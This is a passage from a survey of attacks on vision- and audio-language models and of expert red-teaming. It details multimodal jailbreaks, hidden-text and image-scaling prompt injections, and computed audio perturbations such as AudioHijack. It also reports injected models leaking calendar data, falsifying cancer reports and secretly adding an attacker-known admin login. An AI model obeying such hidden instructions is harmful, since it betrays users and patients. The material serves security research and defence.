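*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Gatys and Palaskar, 2026) reports a similar gap when the form of the answer changes. Gatys and Palaskar made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether the model should reply in words or mark a place in the picture. Five models refused the requests to mark a place less often, by an average of 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the subject. Both requests in a pair use the same picture, so checking each input separately is unlikely to explain the gap. Extra training on two of the models raised refusals by 64 to 85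 points on a subject the training had not covered.

The evidence for separate checks comes mainly from GPT-4V. OpenAI had said that it used software to detect harmful text in pictures. Cutting the text into fragments doubled the attack's success rate without changing the request, presumably because the software checked each picture separately and found nothing harmful. Making the text hard to see without splitting it also raised the rate, to 52%. In both cases GPT-4V still read the request and answered it, so the filter had been blocking requests that the model itself did not reliably refuse.

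Checking inputs separately could also be a weakness within the model itself. Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 harmful typed questions with either a related or an unrelated photograph. With an unrelated photograph, the attack succeeded on only 5% of questions about illegal activity and 2% of those about hate speech. A related photograph raised both rates considerably. The researchers suggest that a related picture activates the connection between vision and language, which developers usually train without safety examples. That would be another gap in training that appears only when the inputs are related.

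More recent work has examined refusal inside the model, where researchers can often find a direction in the internal vectors that causes refusal when strengthened and compliance when removed. *Compositional Unalignment* cites a study in which this signal collapsed in the middle layers when the picture and the text conflicted. If the finding is general, a model could have learned to refuse harmful requests in pictures and in text, yet still fail to refuse some combinations of the two.

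A clean test would start with a model that reliably refuses a set of requests, both when they are typed and when they are written in a single picture. Testers would then split the same requests into parts that are harmless on their own. GPT-5 comes close to meeting the first condition, and it also resisted MM-SafetyBench's method of dividing the request between text and picture. But the key phrase in that method is often harmful by itself, so a check on the picture alone could have caught it. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide better material in *MME-Safety*, which tests 17 models on requests labelled for how well the harm is hidden in each input.

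### Changing text and sound together

An attacker can also state a request openly and use both inputs to weaken the model's refusal, rather than to hide the request's meaning as splitting does. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) describes this attack on four open models that take text and sound.

In their white-box attack, the user types a harmful request, adds a computed string of characters and attaches a recording with a small computed change. The recording can be music, an audiobook or a telephone conversation, and does not contain the request. For a request *q*, the attack tries to

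minimise *ℓ*(*y*; *q* + *s*, *x* + *δ*),

where *s* is the added text, *x* is the recording, *δ* is the change to it, and *ℓ* is a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a compliant phrase *y*. The search changes *s* with Greedy Coordinate Gradient and *δ* with the ordinary gradient, and each update takes the other into account. The researchers computed one string and one recording from eight requests, then tested them on 480 others.

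They report that the joint attack succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacks on a single input. These ratios depend heavily on which single-input attack is used for comparison. A twentyfold increase is possible only if that attack succeeds on 5% of requests or fewer. On Qwen2-Audio, the best text attack already succeeded on 91% of requests, so a joint attack could succeed at most 1.1 times as often. On Qwen2.5-Omni, text alone reached 59% and the joint attack reached 79% in the best setting the researchers analysed, a 1.3-fold increase.

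Attacks using text alone succeeded on only 3% of requests to Gemma 3n, a small Google model, even when the added string was four times as long as the one used on the Qwen models. Sound alone was also weak. Combining the two produced many more successes, but the rate was high only when the recording was music. A joint attack has more values to change than a text attack, which could by itself explain a gain. The failure of the longer string makes that explanation less likely here and suggests that the sound had an effect the text could not produce.

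The text and the sound can be computed separately. When the researchers computed the text first and then the sound, the search took a quarter to a sixth of the time, but the success rate was about 10 points lower on average. The gap shrank as the added text became longer. A tester who already has a text attack can therefore add sound to it in fairly little time.

Before this study, the researchers had tried combining known text jailbreaks with silence or random noise. This worked on Qwen2-Audio but had no effect on Google's Gemini. They did not test whether the computed version also works on closed models. A filter on the typed text could still recognise the request.

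### Recombining elementary strategies

Most attacks in this section combine several tricks, such as rewording a request, putting it in a picture and disguising the letters. Zhao and colleagues broke published attacks down into 30 elementary strategies, 15 for text and 15 for pictures, and sorted them into three levels. Structural strategies change the layout. Semantic strategies change the apparent purpose, for example by inventing a professional role. Syntactic strategies alter individual characters or pixels.

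For each request, a language model chooses one strategy from each level for the text and one for the picture, six in all. Other models then write the text and generate the picture. If the attack fails, the system can try again, up to ten times in total.

The new method succeeded on 97.7% of the 350 requests on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest rate was 83% on VLGuard. These rates are not directly comparable with FigStep's 5.7% on GPT-5, because FigStep did not get repeated attempts. But the new method needed an average of only 1.9 attempts on GPT-5, so the repeated attempts explain only part of the difference.

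To find out how much each input contributed, the researchers ran the attack on GPT-5 with 50 requests about illegal activities.

| Strategies used | Success rate (%) | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – |
| Picture only | 24 | 8.7 |
| Text only | 94 | 2.4 |
| Text and picture | 100 | 1.9 |

The combination beat text alone by six points, or three requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. It also needed about a fifth fewer attempts. The attack on GPT-5 was therefore mainly a text jailbreak, which the picture made slightly more efficient. The 24% for pictures may understate how effective they can be, because the typed text in that test still contained the original harmful request, which GPT-5's safeguards could recognise.

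Combining the levels made more difference than combining the inputs. Structural strategies alone succeeded on 86% of the same requests. Adding semantic strategies raised this to 98%, and adding syntactic ones raised it to 100%. Each level included strategies for both text and pictures, so it is unclear from these figures which individual strategy worked best, or whether one good text strategy would have done nearly as well as all six.

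The scoring may also have made the method look more successful than it was. GPT-4.1 decided when an attack had succeeded and the system could stop, and it also scored the final results. If it mistook a harmless reply for a harmful one, the search would have ended and the reply would have counted as a success.

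## Instructions hidden by third parties in images and audio, from 2023

In a prompt injection, the user unknowingly passes a third party's hidden instruction to the model. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that this can happen even to a chatbot with no connection to the outside world. The attacker might email a photograph with a job application or put an interesting picture on a website. The victim then gives the image to the chatbot and asks about it.

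The researchers attacked LLaVA and another small open model, PandaGPT, which takes sound as well as images. They first tried writing an instruction on the picture or speaking it in the recording, but this worked on neither model. They also tried altering an input so that the encoder would give it the same vectors as a written instruction. This failed because the vectors for pictures and for words come from separately trained systems and are too far apart. PandaGPT's encoder also represents a whole picture as a single vector, the size that the language model uses for one token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

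The successful attack used a perturbation, computed with white-box access, to make the model begin its reply with words the attacker had chosen. In one demonstration, a user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound and got a phishing message meant to lure them to a malicious website.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found a way to make the attack last. A chatbot can refer back to a conversation only because software sends it the earlier questions and answers again with every new question. Let *q*₁ be the user's first question, *x* + *δ* the altered picture and *w* the attacker's instruction. The perturbation makes the model write *w* in its first reply, as something it has decided to do. When the user asks a second question, *q*₂, the model receives

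*q*₁, *x* + *δ*, *w*, *q*₂

and tends to act on *w*. LLaVA, for instance, went on to talk like a pirate. It could still answer questions about what the altered pictures showed, so the conversation otherwise continued normally.

These were proofs of concept, with no reported success rates. The user would have seen the instruction in the first reply. They might also have noticed the change to the picture, because the researchers set no limit on its size.

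### Text in pictures, October 2023

GPT-4V could read text in pictures well, so an attacker no longer needed a perturbation or access to the model's parameters. Willison (2023) collected several examples in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* within weeks of the model reaching ChatGPT users. In one, Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked GPT-4V what it said. The square contained instructions in off-white text to say it didn't know and to mention a sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain, and GPT-4V followed them.

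Daniel Feldman similarly hid text in an image of a résumé. According to The Decoder, he said the attack did not always work and was sensitive to the exact position of the words.

Johann Rehberger put his instructions in plain view, in the speech bubbles of a cartoon robot, but they did more damage. GPT-4V summarised the user's earlier conversation and put the summary into the web address of a picture on Rehberger's server. When ChatGPT tried to display the picture, it sent the address, including the summary, to the server. Willison was surprised that this worked, because Rehberger had told OpenAI in April that ChatGPT could leak data through pictures.

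### Why a model cannot reliably tell material from instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of the picture as one sequence of vectors, and it computes each word of its answer from all of them. Developers mark where each part begins, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give the markers. Well-written database software, by contrast, keeps commands and data apart, so it treats a command typed into a customer's name field as a name.

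Developers can train a model to ignore more of the commands it finds in pictures, but they can't make it ignore them all, because users want some of them followed. Suppose a user photographs a letter from their landlord and asks for a draft reply. The letter asks the tenant to confirm a date and list any repairs the flat needs, and a good reply does both. If the letter also asks for the tenant's bank password, the model should leave that out. Since all three requests are in the same letter, the model can separate them only by judging what the user would want.

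Willison argues that language models have to be gullible, because they are useful only if they follow the instructions people give them. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) likewise attributes the attacks to a basic limitation of current language models. Some models resist much better than others, but resistance only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that works.

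### How people and models come to see different pictures

Rehberger's speech bubbles would have warned anyone who read them. An attacker can avoid this in three ways.

#### Low-contrast text

People are poor at seeing small differences in brightness, especially against a bright background, so they can miss slightly off-white text on a white background that the model's encoder can still detect. Hiding text this way takes no skill or knowledge of the model. It is the easiest method to detect, since software can increase the picture's contrast or scan it for text before the model receives it.

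#### Text that appears when the system shrinks the picture

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show an instruction once shrunk.

When software shrinks a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, each pixel in the small picture represents a block of 16 in the large one. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can control the entire small picture by changing about 6% of the pixels in the large one. The changed pixels are scattered, so they are hard to notice at full size.

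Smoother methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted sum,

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*p*₁₆,

where *p*₁ to *p*₁₆ are the original pixels and the weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₆ add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, an attacker would have to change the average brightness of the block, which a person might see. But common methods give some pixels much more weight than others, and changing those few has a large effect on the result.

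Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that runs in a text-only window. When a user uploaded a picture, the hidden instruction made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The default settings for the Zapier connection approved every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits also made the attack work on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the uploaded picture at full size, where the instruction was not visible.

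These demonstrations don't show how often the attack succeeds. The attacker also has to know how the target system shrinks images, because methods and their implementations differ. The researchers worked this out by sending test patterns to each system.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or else to show the user exactly what the model will receive. It advises against looking for a safe shrinking method, because attacks are not limited to the common methods. A preview does not help when an assistant fetches images with no user watching.

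Researchers have continued to develop the idea. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes hiding text in finely textured generated scenes, where it becomes easier to recover after the image is shrunk. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a summary of a Black Hat Europe talk, lists audio conversion among other processing steps that an attacker could use.

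#### Computed perturbations

A perturbation like those used against LLaVA need not contain words, so a scanner that looks for text can miss it. It can also have subtler effects than a typed command. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed pictures that make a model answer questions about them in a style, mood or point of view the attacker chooses. The answers still fit the picture, so a user who asks about a chart might get an accurate description with an unduly optimistic tone.

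In the 2023 attack, the instruction appeared in the model's first reply, which could give the attack away. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* describes an attack that avoids this. Small perturbations to an image leave the model behaving normally at first and trigger a harmful reply several turns later, when the user has less reason to suspect the image.

Perturbations that control what a model writes rarely work on unrelated models, so hidden text is usually a more practical way to hijack a closed model.

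### False reports on medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, measured how hidden text could affect a diagnosis. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy, and asked four commercial models to describe each image with and without an injected instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The study covered 594 attacks. Figures are percentages, and a "miss" means that the model did not report the lesion.

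| Model | Organ identified | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59 | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 74 | 41 | 92 |

All four models missed many more cancers after an injection, and every type of image was vulnerable. The last column combines results for instructions typed with the request, written on the image, and written on an image sent just before it, although the third method did less harm overall. Even the best model missed about one cancer in six without any attack, although the researchers had picked lesions that looked highly suspicious.

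Low-contrast text was about as harmful as clearly visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less harmful on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions when the text was clearly visible and 14% when it was low-contrast, perhaps because the model could not read it.

Clusmann and colleagues then tried adding an instruction to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and doing both. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instruction reduced the success rate of injections against it from 65% to 28%, which would still be far too high for a hospital.

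The attacker in this study needs access to the image before it reaches the model. The researchers suggest that somebody could tamper with a disc from an outside clinic, or use a malicious browser extension to change what a doctor sends. Anyone with that access could also edit the tumour out of the scan, but adding a sentence takes far less skill. Text can also get into medical images by accident. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) discusses marks on real tissue slides as "incidental" injections.

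The four models date from 2024. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), using 100 clips of surgical video and questions such as whether a patient was bleeding or a needle was in view. False text shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50%, OpenAI's o4-mini from 65% to 24%, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Brief text at the start or end of a clip had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy stayed above 70%.

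On ten clips that showed bleeding, overlaid text that imitated information from the surgical equipment reduced o4-mini's accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as obviously out-of-place text did. It had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 93%.

The text in the bleeding test was a false statement, such as "No bleeding detected", rather than a command. It resembles the handwritten "iPod" that misled CLIP in 2021. When the researchers asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before reaching a verdict, the models already made errors in those assessments. Training a model not to follow commands in images might not solve this problem, because the model also has to treat the text's claims as possibly false.

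### InkJect and coding assistants

Coding assistants often collect their own material, including pictures the user has never opened. In July 2026, the South African technology news site IT-Online reported on an attack that uses such pictures, which the security company DeepKeep had named InkJect. DeepKeep placed instructions in an image in a public repository, a shared store of program code. A developer then asked a model to build something based on the repository, and the model retrieved and read the image while doing so.

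In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page on a website. Without telling the developer, the model also added a member login system with an administrator account whose credentials the attacker knew. DeepKeep found GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 susceptible to varying degrees, and reported the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic.

InkJect's white text on a white background is essentially what Goodside used in 2023, although DeepKeep called it a new class of vulnerability. DeepKeep says that models which would flag and refuse a malicious instruction in typed text followed it when it was in an image. Slanting or distorting the text also defeated scanners that look for words in pictures, although the models could still read it. IT-Online's report gives no success rates, and DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, so the demonstration is best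 read as proof that the attack can work on models from 2026.

Another demonstration from the same month, Ghostcommit, exploited the way programmers check one another's work. According to the security company Malwarebytes, the academic ASSET Research Group put instructions in a picture and added a reference to it in a file of guidance for coding assistants. A human reviewer may read the proposed code carefully but skip the picture. The assistant follows the instructions later, while working on a different task.

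*Repeat-After-Me* (2026), published by Meta, helps to show how dangerous such attacks are to leading commercial models. It reports that injections in text can succeed almost every time, while earlier injections in pictures were much less effective at causing serious harm. A picture that merely distracts the model cannot make it misuse a tool, because the model has to write a long command with exactly the right names and details. The paper reports that its new method raised the average success rate for triggering a tool in a single attempt from 8.7% to 31.7%. That is low for a jailbreak, but an attacker who puts the picture on a busy website can reach many assistants at once.

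### AudioHijack

A recording is harder for a user to check than a picture, because the user has to listen to all of it. In AudioHijack, presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Chen and colleagues systematically tested injection through recordings on 13 open audio-language models. Like the 2023 attack on PandaGPT, their attack makes the model write the attacker's instruction in its own reply and then act on it.

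A recording computed for one question often fails with another. On Voxtral Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, such recordings succeeded between 18% and 65% of the time when the user gave a different instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore computed each recording against 100 instructions together. They looked for an altered recording *x̂* that would

minimise the average of *ℓ*(*y*; *q*, *x̂*) over the instructions *q*,

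where *y* is the reply the attacker wants and *ℓ* falls as *y* becomes more likely.

They also increased the model's attention to the recording. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. In failed attacks, most of the weight had gone to the user's words, so the search favoured changes that shifted weight to the recording. With both techniques, attacks on Voxtral Mini succeeded at least 77% of the time for every kind of misbehaviour, on instructions that the researchers had not used in the search.

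#### Six kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers tried to make models claim that they could hear nothing, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, pass on a malicious link, adopt a different persona, or misuse a tool. They used three language models to judge the first five kinds of attack. For tool misuse, they checked whether the model had made the right tool call.

Success averaged between 84% and 94% for the first five kinds, over 13,000 trials. SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates from 15% to 42%. It leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments because it converts sound into only 1,000 different tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models.

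Only three of the models could use tools, and the overall range of 79% to 96% comes from tests on them. The attack had the highest average success rate when it told the model to run a web search that the user had not asked for. The average was lowest for a two-step task, reading the user's calendar and emailing the contents to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Mini resisted more often mainly because it often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

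The effect is weaker in longer recordings. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, a small Google model responded 97% of the time as if the recording were silent. With a ten-minute recording, the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds instead of 15 raised it to 89%.

#### Changes that sound like an echo

When somebody speaks in a room, a microphone picks up the voice and then many fainter copies of it from the walls. Engineers call this reverberation. AudioHijack imitates it. Most attacks add a separate noise to the recording, but this one adds delayed copies of the recording to itself:

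*x̂*(*t*) = *k*₀*x*(*t*) + *k*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + *k*₂*x*(*t* − 2) + …

Here *x*(*t*) is the original sound at moment *t*, and *k*₀, *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the strengths of the copies. In a real room, the walls determine these strengths. The attacker computes them separately for each short stretch of the recording and keeps them close to a real room's values.

Unlike the ultrasonic commands of 2017, AudioHijack's changes are within the range of hearing, although some press accounts wrongly called the altered recordings inaudible. A listener hears a recording with some echo. The study had no human listeners, so it is uncertain whether people would find this suspicious. Its claim that the changes are imperceptible rests on software measurements. On a standard estimate of speech quality, which has a maximum of about 4.5, AudioHijack's recordings scored 3.16, compared with 2.23 for the better of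 two conventional methods. But the researchers compared AudioHijack's recordings with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the score does not count the echo as a change.

#### Voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI

AudioHijack needs the parameters of the target or of a close relative. For its tests on commercial voice agents, Chen and colleagues computed recordings on open models from the same companies and sent the files to the agents. The percentages that succeeded were:

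| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral AI) | Voxtral Small (Mistral AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The first two agents run versions of models that anyone can download. Voxtral Small shares its encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a much larger language model, and the attack worked less well on it, especially when the model had to write an exact web address. The tests on all three agents used only recordings that had already worked on the open models. The figures therefore show how often those successful recordings also worked on the agents, and an attacker who could not select recordings this way would succeed less often.

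The results provide little evidence about voice assistants whose underlying models are not related to a public one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks still transfer poorly between model families, and they did not test phones, smart speakers or other complete products. They reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral AI with examples, and published their code.

#### Defences against AudioHijack

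No defences had been designed for this attack, so the researchers adapted several from other settings. Adding a warning and examples of injections to the model's instructions reduced the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. This check almost never caught a false refusal or a claim that the recording was silent, because these replies look like honest answers.

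Another approach detects computed attacks by their fragility. If hiding part of the recording from the model changes its answer a lot, the recording may be an attack. When the detector was set to miss attacks and raise false alarms at the same rate, that rate was between 21% and 36%. Ordinary changes to the sound, such as filtering, did little better than guessing, probably because they do not remove the artificial echo.

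AudioHijack works partly by drawing the model's attention away from the user's words, and the best detector used a simple classifier to recognise the resulting pattern. The detector found 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. In a test where the attacker knew about the detector and shifted attention less strongly, the detector found only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. An attacker who optimised directly against the detector might do better still. This defence requires access to the model's internal values, so it suits the company that runs the model rather than a customer who connects to it.

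### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

An injection that changes only the text of an answer still has to mislead a person, who may notice that something is wrong, but a model with tools can act before anyone reads its answer. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, notes that the more privileges an application has, the more damage an injection can do. For example, a hidden sentence that makes one assistant write an odd summary might cause another with access to email to empty a mailbox.

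The blogger Eric (2026), in *多模態注入* ("Multimodal injection"), recommends checking separately whether a hidden instruction reached the model, whether the model obeyed it, and whether the system let the model do something it should not. Filters and training address the first two problems, but every filter and model described here sometimes fails. Ordinary software controls what the system lets the model do, and it can enforce a rule every time.

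The calendar theft from Gemini CLI was possible because the assistant could read private data, send it to any address, and do both without asking. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the theft, even after the injection had succeeded. An assistant that summarises recordings, for example, doesn't need to send email, and one that does need to could be limited to addresses the user has already approved. Permission to display images can also be dangerous, since Rehberger's attack used nothing else to send out a conversation.

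When a user needs a risky action, the system can prompt them to confirm it. Trail of Bits recommends this for every sensitive tool call that text in an image could trigger, and considers it a stronger defence than changing how systems shrink images. The software around the model should generate the prompt and show the real recipient and contents. Voxtral Mini generated its own confirmation requests, and the attacker still got the calendar in 59% of attempts, because a hijacked model can skip this step.

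Confirmation requests work less well if they appear so often that people approve everything. The developer in DeepKeep's test had asked for changes to the website, so a request to approve changes would have looked normal, and only reading the code would have revealed the extra login. An injection that produces a false medical report doesn't trigger a request, because it involves no tool. In such cases, Clusmann and colleagues recommend that a human expert check the result and take responsibility for it.

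## Red-teaming exercises with domain experts, from 2023

A person with no medical training can tell whether a model refused a request, but not whether it described the correct lung. Developers therefore also recruit domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a field such as medicine or biology rather than skill in attacking models. OpenAI has run exercises with outside experts since 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues explain how the company designs them.

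### Questions, threat models and testers

Developers begin an exercise by deciding what they want to find out. Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area of testing a starting hypothesis about what could go wrong, whom it would harm, and who or what would cause it. For the natural sciences, testers might ask whether the model makes a dangerous task faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. This is more informative than asking whether the model will discuss a dangerous subject, since textbooks also cover such subjects. Some threat models have no attacker, as when a patient trusts a wrong answer.

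OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know which new abilities to expect. The experts can then narrow these areas or add others. The company therefore keeps a good deal of control over the scope, and it also decides what to do about the findings. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. This does not prove that a developer should have withheld one, since some problems can be fixed before release. But the researchers point out that conflicts of interest may mean a company's own testers never recommend stopping a release, and that outside testers who would recommend it often have no power to stop it. Ahmad and colleagues accept part of this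 criticism, writing that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding companies accountable for the risks that testers discover.

The experts a developer needs depend on the questions the exercise is meant to answer. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised areas including the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people who understood misinformation and bias in pictures. OpenAI also considers testers' languages, ages and home countries.

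Developers can instead hire members of the public through online job platforms, which is easier on a large scale. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, these crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to concentrate on subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, so more complex risks could go untested. Experts had more time and explored in more depth, but the developer chooses them, and that choice can bias which risks they look for.

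Expert testing is also expensive. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with less money may not be able to do it on a useful scale. Two of the exercises in the 2024 review lasted six or seven months before release. Developers usually published what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid experts, so an independent body would struggle to tell whether it could afford a similar exercise.

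Red-teaming can harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and spend hours with abusive material. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Audio may increase the harm. OpenAI restricted GPT-4o's erotic and violent speech partly because it thought such content might be more harmful spoken than written.

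### Model version, instructions and interface

Testers can work on an early version of a model, the released product, or something in between. An early version without safeguards shows what the model itself can do, while there is still time to change its training. However, Ahmad and colleagues warn that such versions are harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. Some findings will also be out of date once the developer adds safeguards. A later version shows which problems the safeguards fail to prevent. Only the released product has every protection, including monitoring and action against users' accounts, but by then the public is already using it.

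Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) supports testing complete systems as well as models. This is particularly relevant to images and sound, because a test that feeds files directly to a model would miss an instruction that appears only when an application shrinks a picture, or an ultrasonic command that a phone's microphone turns into speech.

When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them follow whatever seems promising. For a known risk, it may specify the subject, the threat model and the format for reporting results. Instructions can also describe the model's abilities, its existing safeguards and the areas the company considers most important.

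The interface affects who can take part and what they notice. A programming interface lets testers send large numbers of inputs automatically, but a radiologist who does not code could do little with it. The consumer product is easier to use and closer to real conditions. OpenAI has also used a platform that shows several replies to one prompt side by side, so a tester can quickly see whether a mistake recurs.

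### Recording findings and comparing them with policy

Testers usually record the prompt and reply, the type of problem, and how serious they think it is. OpenAI also asks for notes on how they judged the severity. These notes are important in expert testing because the employee who reads the report may not see why a medical answer is dangerous.

Ahmad and colleagues say that records will have to become more detailed as models handle more kinds of input and use more tools. A transcript, for example, would not let anyone reproduce a failure caused by background noise. The record would need to include the original sound file and any images exactly as the tester submitted them.

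A detailed record of a successful attack could also help someone repeat it. OpenAI therefore limits who can see sensitive findings, but this makes it harder for outsiders to assess an exercise. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. The researchers argue that reports should at least identify important risks that testers knowingly left out. They also want developers to publish what the exercises cost, which would reveal little to an attacker.

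After the testing, staff decide whether an existing policy covers each finding and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, the company has to write one or decide how it wants the model to behave. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices was one such case. In a clip OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's, though the tester had not asked for this. Voice imitation can be used for fraud, and Ahmad and colleagues explain that the company also saw it as a fault in the product, because the assistant is supposed to keep its preset voice. The finding led to new tests and safeguards.

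### What experts found in GPT-4V

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes an exercise on the risks of adding image input to GPT-4. It groups the most useful feedback into six areas: science, medical advice, stereotyping, disinformation, hateful content, and weaknesses in how the model handled images.

The medically trained testers considered use by both patients seeking advice and professionals at work. They found that GPT-4V could confuse left and right in medical scans. By convention, doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the picture shows the left side of the body. A model that does not apply this convention could report a problem on the wrong side, which might lead to treatment of a healthy organ.

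A specialist in attacking models would probably miss this error, because there is no refusal to overcome and the reply contains nothing forbidden. Someone who does not know the convention might even think the wrong answer was correct, since it matches the side of the picture where the problem appears.

The scientific testers found similar mistakes. When two labels were close together in a diagram, GPT-4V sometimes merged them into a term that did not exist. In one diagram it combined the name of a type of stem cell with a label about how cells divide. Anyone outside the field could mistake the result for a real term. The model also misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, although it recognised some poisonous mushrooms.

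Testers also need scientific knowledge to judge how dangerous a harmful answer is. GPT-4V gave information about making a synthetic opioid, but its answers on such subjects could contain errors that made them less useful to a criminal. The same kind of error can endanger someone who asks the model whether a substance or a mushroom is safe.

Other faults took less specialised knowledge to find. When testers showed the model several flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. It gave the historical meaning of the Templar cross but missed its modern use by hate groups in the United States. It sometimes wrote praise for hate figures when testers showed their pictures without naming them.

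Blind and partially sighted people provided another kind of expertise, because they knew in which everyday situations they would have to rely on the model. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for them, tried GPT-4V with a group that grew from nearly 200 users to 16,000, though this was not a red-teaming exercise. One user reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that was not there. Be My Eyes warned the users not to rely on the model for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

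OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was not fit for any medical function. Its account gives examples of the experts' findings but no error rates. OpenAI also did not give the same task to a separate group of attack specialists, which would have shown directly what the domain experts added.

### Two ways to score Claude 3

Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in a more structured way in 2024. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, the company's Trust and Safety team held conversations with the models about pictures related to subjects such as child safety, weapons, fraud and violent extremism. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) adds that, before release, outside testers also examined how well the models refused harmful images and text. For its wider policy testing, the company works with specialist organisations such as Thorn, which advises on child safety.

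The team judged every reply with two tests. A reply passed the first if it was harmless under Anthropic's policies, and the second if the model had also identified the picture correctly and given a thorough, informative answer. Claude 3 Opus passed the first test on 370 of 378 prompts (97.9%), and Claude 3 Sonnet on 375 (99.2%). The five-prompt difference could easily be due to chance.

The second test found problems that these high scores did not reflect. The models sometimes misidentified what was in a picture. They also sometimes failed to notice or acknowledge that a picture was harmful, especially when the accompanying text seemed innocent. A reply with either fault can still be harmless. For example, a model that mistakes a weapon for a kitchen tool may, by luck, give no dangerous advice about it.

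Anthropic intended the results partly as a baseline for comparing later models. The results do not measure how often Claude 3 gave harmful answers to the public, because the testers chose sensitive subjects and the score depends on how difficult they made the prompts.

### GPT-4o's four phases

For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Between them, the testers spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

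| Phase | Testers | Inputs | Outputs | Version of the model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Early, still in development | One exchange |
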